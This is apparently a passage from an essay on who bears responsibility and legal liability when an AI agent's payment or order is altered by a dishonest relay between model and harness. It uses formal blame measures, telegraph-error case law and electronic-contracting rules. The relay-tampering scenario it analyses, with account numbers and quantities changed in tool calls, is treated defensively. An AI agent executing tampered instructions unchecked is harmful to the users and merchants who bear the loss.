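It may be right to call some harms accidents because nobody had good reason to expect them. But a company could avoid learning about a risk so that it could later claim it couldn't have foreseen the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) identifies a similar problem in rules that make an operator liable based on how much it controls an agent, because an operator could then escape liability by failing to control the agent. The control principle doesn't have to lead to this result, since the operator usually controls whether to supervise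 the agent at all.

Blame can also fall on someone who had too little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to get the blame. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The moral version instead protects the technology and its makers but harms the operator.

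If a manager approves 200 payments a day and a relay changes the account number on one of them before the approval screen appears, the log will show that a person approved a payment to a thief. Whether the manager had any real control depends on whether the screen showed the expected account number as well as the changed one, and left enough time to compare them.

### A degree of responsibility

We can make some of these judgements more precise by asking how close the outcome came to depending on each party. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

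1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's conduct made the difference. A party that isn't a cause of the outcome scores 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, changing any one of the six votes would reverse the result, so k = 0 and each of the six voters scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so k = 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

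Suppose a relay changes the account number in the caterer's payment. The agent could read the payment back over a separate connection before releasing it, and so could a guard, a program that approves payments for the company. Either check would stop the payment, but neither program checks. The caterer would have received the money if the relay had left the account number unchanged, or if either the agent or the guard had checked. Each of the three could have changed the outcome alone, so each scores 1.

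Suppose instead that the payment passes through two dishonest relays. One changes the account number and the other changes the sort code, which identifies the bank branch. Either change alone would keep the money from the caterer, so one relay's honesty would matter only if the other were honest too. Each relay therefore has k = 1 and a score of 1/2.

| | One dishonest relay | Two dishonest relays |
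|---|---|---|
| Each dishonest relay | 1 | 1/2 |
| Agent that didn't check | 1 | 1 |
| Guard that didn't check | 1 | 1 |

With one relay, the measure doesn't distinguish the tamperer from the careless checkers. With two relays, the checkers score higher than the tamperers. Adding more tamperers lowers each tamperer's score, while every careless checker still scores 1, however many there are.

The relays score 1/2 each only if both changes contribute to the loss. Suppose the first relay puts in the thief's details, and the second would have done the same but they are already there. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. Billy scores 0, and so would the second relay, even though its operator was just as willing to steal. Suzy scores 1 if we allow for the possibility that Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if we rule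 this out because his aim is perfect.

The result also depends on whom we include. A signature that the harness checked would also have exposed the change, so the provider's decision not to sign could score 1 too. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal. Such a definition might count the tampering as a cause but not the missing signature, since providers don't normally sign tool calls.

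In general causal models, the degree of responsibility is very hard to compute. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) applies the concept to plans in which each team member has a part to carry out, much as each component does on an execution path. It proves that the degree of responsibility can be computed efficiently for many such plans.

### How knowledge separates the tamperer from the careless

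Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame that depends on what a party believed before acting. We list the situations the party thought possible, work out its degree of responsibility in each, and take the average weighted by probability:

blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)

In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Since each marksman thought there was a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

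Suppose the relay's operator believes there is an 80 percent chance that nobody will check the payment. The agent believes there is a 1 percent chance that the relay will change the payment, and a 50 percent chance that the guard would miss such a change. The guard also puts the chance of a change at 1 percent, but it is configured on the assumption that the agent never checks.

| Party | Calculation | Degree of blame |
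|---|---|---|
| Relay's operator | 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |
| Agent | 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.005 |
| Guard | 0.01 × 1 × 1 | 0.01 |

The relay's operator now scores at least 80 times as high as the other two. For the agent and the guard, the scores measure how risky their conduct was given the information they had. Any moral blame belongs to the people who designed them or decided how to use them.

The degree of blame changes if we ask what a party should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know about the danger, so the degree of blame is 0 based on the doctor's own beliefs. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about this well-documented side effect and measured the patient's blood pressure. Likewise, if a security bulletin had made 60 percent the reasonable estimate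 of the chance of tampering, the agent's degree of blame would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

This definition also removes some of the luck in the example of the two developers. If they had the same beliefs when they chose their relays, they have the same degree of blame, whichever relay turned out to be dishonest. Luck can still affect what they knew, since only one may have happened to see a warning.

The definition deliberately leaves out intentions and alternative actions. An operator who knows that a software fault redirects payments and does nothing gets the same score as a thief with the same beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that what the psychologist Bernard Weiner calls "blame" is roughly their blameworthiness combined with intention. Two thieves who know about each other would also each get about half the score of one acting alone, though few people would think that having an accomplice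 halves a thief's guilt.

A low score also does not show that skipping the check was reasonable. If the check took almost no effort and the payment was large, even a 1 percent risk might have justified checking.

### Who paid for garbled telegrams

Long before computers, courts had to decide who bears the cost of altered messages. In the English case *Henkel v Pape* (1870), a buyer agreed to take three rifles, but a telegraph clerk made a mistake and the seller claimed that the buyer had ordered fifty. The court found no contract for fifty rifles because the telegraph office had authority only to transmit the message as the buyer had worded it. The Eighth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, quotes this reasoning in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Cowin & Co* (1927).

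The Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1887) reached the opposite result. A lumber dealer offered 800,000 laths, thin strips of wood, at "two ten net cash", meaning $2.10 per thousand. The telegram arrived without the word "ten", and the customer accepted what looked like an offer at $2.00. The court held that the dealer had to honour the lower price but could recover the $80 difference from the telegraph company.

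The court's main reason for holding the sender responsible was that the sender, not the recipient, chooses how to send a message. Business would also slow down if recipients couldn't rely on the telegrams they received. The court made exceptions for forged messages, where the supposed sender hadn't used the telegraph at all, and for recipients who had reason to suspect an error.

Western Union had offered to telegraph messages back to the sending office for comparison, for an extra half of the normal rate. If a message was not repeated in this way, the company's terms limited its liability to the price of the telegram. The Maine court held that this limit was void because telegraph companies served the public and could not contract out of their duty of care, but it acknowledged that many decisions in other states had gone the other way. In Britain, Hansard's *Telegraphic blunders*, a record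 of parliamentary questions from 1894, reports that a sender had to pay 12 shillings to correct the telegraph office's mistake. The Postmaster General expressed regret but pointed to a notice on the telegram forms that excluded liability.

According to the Eighth Circuit, American courts were moving towards the English rule by 1927. In the case before it, a supplier had offered steel for a school for $29,100, but the telegram gave the price as $25,100. The customer used that price in its own successful bid. The supplier later agreed to provide the steel for $25,600, which was $2,009.46 below its costs, and sued Western Union for the difference. The supplier lost on appeal because the court held that the altered offer had never bound it, so it had accepted the low price voluntarily.

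A sender who honours an altered message may therefore be able to recover the loss under only one of the two rules. But the Eighth Circuit held that a telegraph company owes a duty to both sender and recipient, so either can sue it for damage its errors cause.

Under Germany's civil code, the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, a sender whose message arrives with the wrong content can cancel it if they would not have knowingly sent it. The sender must cancel promptly after discovering the error and compensate the recipient for losses from relying on the message, up to what the recipient would have gained if the message had been valid. The sender owes no compensation if the recipient knew about the error or should have noticed it.

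### Rules for electronic orders

Suppose a company's agent orders 50 chairs, and the merchant receives an order for 500. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that most states have adopted, has a rule for changes during transmission. In the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10*, the rule applies when the parties have agreed on a procedure to detect changes. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can cancel the effect of any change that the other would have caught by following it.

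For example, the company and the merchant might agree to attach a checksum to each order. If the company attaches one and the merchant's software ignores it, the company can refuse the extra 450 chairs. If they never agreed on a procedure, or both ignored it, this rule doesn't help either of them, and the result usually depends on their contract and other law.

The section separately protects a person who makes a mistake when using another party's automated system, such as someone who mistakenly types 500 into a shop's website. The person can cancel if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them.

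The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has legal force only where a state enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

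The guide explains that attribution identifies the person behind the system's output but doesn't determine who is liable. It treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality, so the software cannot be responsible. The company can still have a claim against whoever supplied the system.

Article 8 limits how far the other side can rely on an unexpected action. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the merchant cannot rely on the order for 500 chairs if both of these conditions hold:

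- The company could not reasonably have expected the order.
- The merchant knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company didn't expect it.

The article covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties, but not a person's typing mistakes. Because both conditions must hold, a surprised buyer still bears the risk if the order looks normal to the merchant. A state can also enact the rest of the model law without this article, in which case the company has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake or another existing rule.

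Some protection for users seems necessary. Ooi argues in *Contracts Formed by Software* that treating software as a mere tool is too harsh, because it binds users even when the software malfunctions. Article 8 softens this result only when the merchant had reason to notice the problem.

It can be hard to say what the merchant knew if no person read the order. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) points out that a business relying on automated contracting is usually unaware that it has made a contract, so it cannot know at that moment about the other side's mistake. A rule requiring actual knowledge would then protect the business however obvious the mistake was. In a case that reached Singapore's Court of Appeal, a programming error led one trading program to accept another's offer to exchange cryptocurrencies at 250 times the market rate. The majority considered what the programmer had known, and the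 trades stood. Article 8 avoids part of the problem because its test also covers what the merchant should have known.

Businesses can settle some of these questions by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, have drafted terms for the European Law Institute, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute has not approved. It offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

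| Definition | Is the order for 500 chairs unexpected? |
|---|---|
| Outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | No, if the contract allows orders of up to 1,000 |
| Not reasonable for the parties to expect | Perhaps, if the company has never ordered more than 50 |
| Outside the parameters or objectives the user set | Yes, if the company gave its agent a limit of 100 |

The draft also offers four ways to deal with such an outcome. Under the simplest, the company doesn't bear the legal effects of the order. Under another, it can object promptly and ask the merchant to agree to cancel. The other two release the company but require it to give prompt notice. One of these lets the company keep the order if it wants the chairs, and the other holds the company to the order if it doesn't give notice in time. A company that agrees to a notice requirement therefore has a strong reason to check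 what its agent has ordered.

### One altered order and five parties

Now suppose a relay made the change. The company's manager asked an agent for 50 chairs, and the provider's model wrote the correct order. The relay changed the quantity to 500, and the harness sent the altered order to the merchant. The merchant's software charged £10,000 instead of £1,000, and the merchant spent £300 on delivery. The manager objected as soon as the chairs arrived.

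If we treat the relay like a telegraph company, the main rules give different answers:

| Rule | Must the company take 500 chairs? | What happens to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| *Henkel v Pape* | No | The merchant bears the delivery cost unless it can recover it from the relay |
| *Ayer* | Yes, unless the merchant had reason to suspect an error | The company can claim its loss from the relay |
| German civil code | No, because it objected promptly | The company compensates the merchant, unless the merchant should have noticed |
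| Section 10 | No, if only the merchant skipped an agreed check that would have caught the change | Otherwise the contract and other law decide |
| Model law, including article 8 | Yes, unless it could not have expected the order and the merchant should have known this | Other law decides who is liable |

The comparison with the telegraph is imperfect because a telegraph company stood between the two businesses, whereas this relay stands between the model and the harness, both on the buyer's side. The merchant received what the buyer's harness sent. A court could therefore treat the change as an internal mistake, as if one employee had misread another's note. Section 10 may not apply, because it covers changes in a transmission between the parties. Article 8 fits better because it covers third-party interference with a system's output and isn't limited to changes between the buyer and the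 merchant.

**The user.** The company is the natural starting point, because it used the agent and would have benefited from the purchase. The reasoning in *Ayer* also points to the company, since only the company could choose its relay. That reasoning is weaker if the harness came with the relay already selected. In practice, if the company paid by card, reversing the payment may settle the matter before any court does. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the financial institution behind a purchase can often reverse it if the buyer believes the agent exceeded its authority. The merchant would then have to recover the chairs and its delivery costs.

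The merchant may share responsibility if it should have noticed the error. The price was normal, but the quantity was ten times what the manager had asked for. If the company had ordered 50 chairs every year, the merchant arguably should have asked for confirmation. If the merchant had never dealt with the company and often sold 500 chairs at a time, it had no reason to suspect an error. The law is unsettled on how much checking is required of a merchant whose software accepts orders without human review.

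The relay's operator is the obvious party to sue, whether the change came from theft, sabotage or a software fault. But its terms may exclude liability. The Maine court rejected such a clause because telegraph companies received privileges from the public and owed it a duty of care in return. An ordinary relay has no such privileges, so the same argument may fail, although deliberate tampering should be harder to excuse than carelessness. The operator may also be anonymous. *Law at the Speed of AI* considers a system in which only registered agents with an identified responsible person can make transactions. This would identify the buyer, who is already known here, but not necessarily the relay's operator.

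The model wrote the correct order, and the model provider's stored copy could prove it. The remaining argument against the provider is that it didn't sign the order. That claim would be hard to win while signing isn't normal practice, but it could become stronger if other providers start signing their tool calls and customers come to expect it.

The harness maker may have a degree of responsibility of 1, because the harness could have asked the manager to confirm any order above £1,000. Whether the maker has to pay depends on its contract with the company and on whether a court considers the missing safeguard careless. Harnesses vary widely, and there is no settled standard for which safeguards they need.

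In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of fault. It would not help with the chairs, because this company has lost only money and the directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It could matter if a relay inserted a command that destroyed someone's family photographs, but that person would still have to show that the harness was defective. Courts haven't yet decided whether running tool calls without verifying where they came from is enough to make a harness defective.
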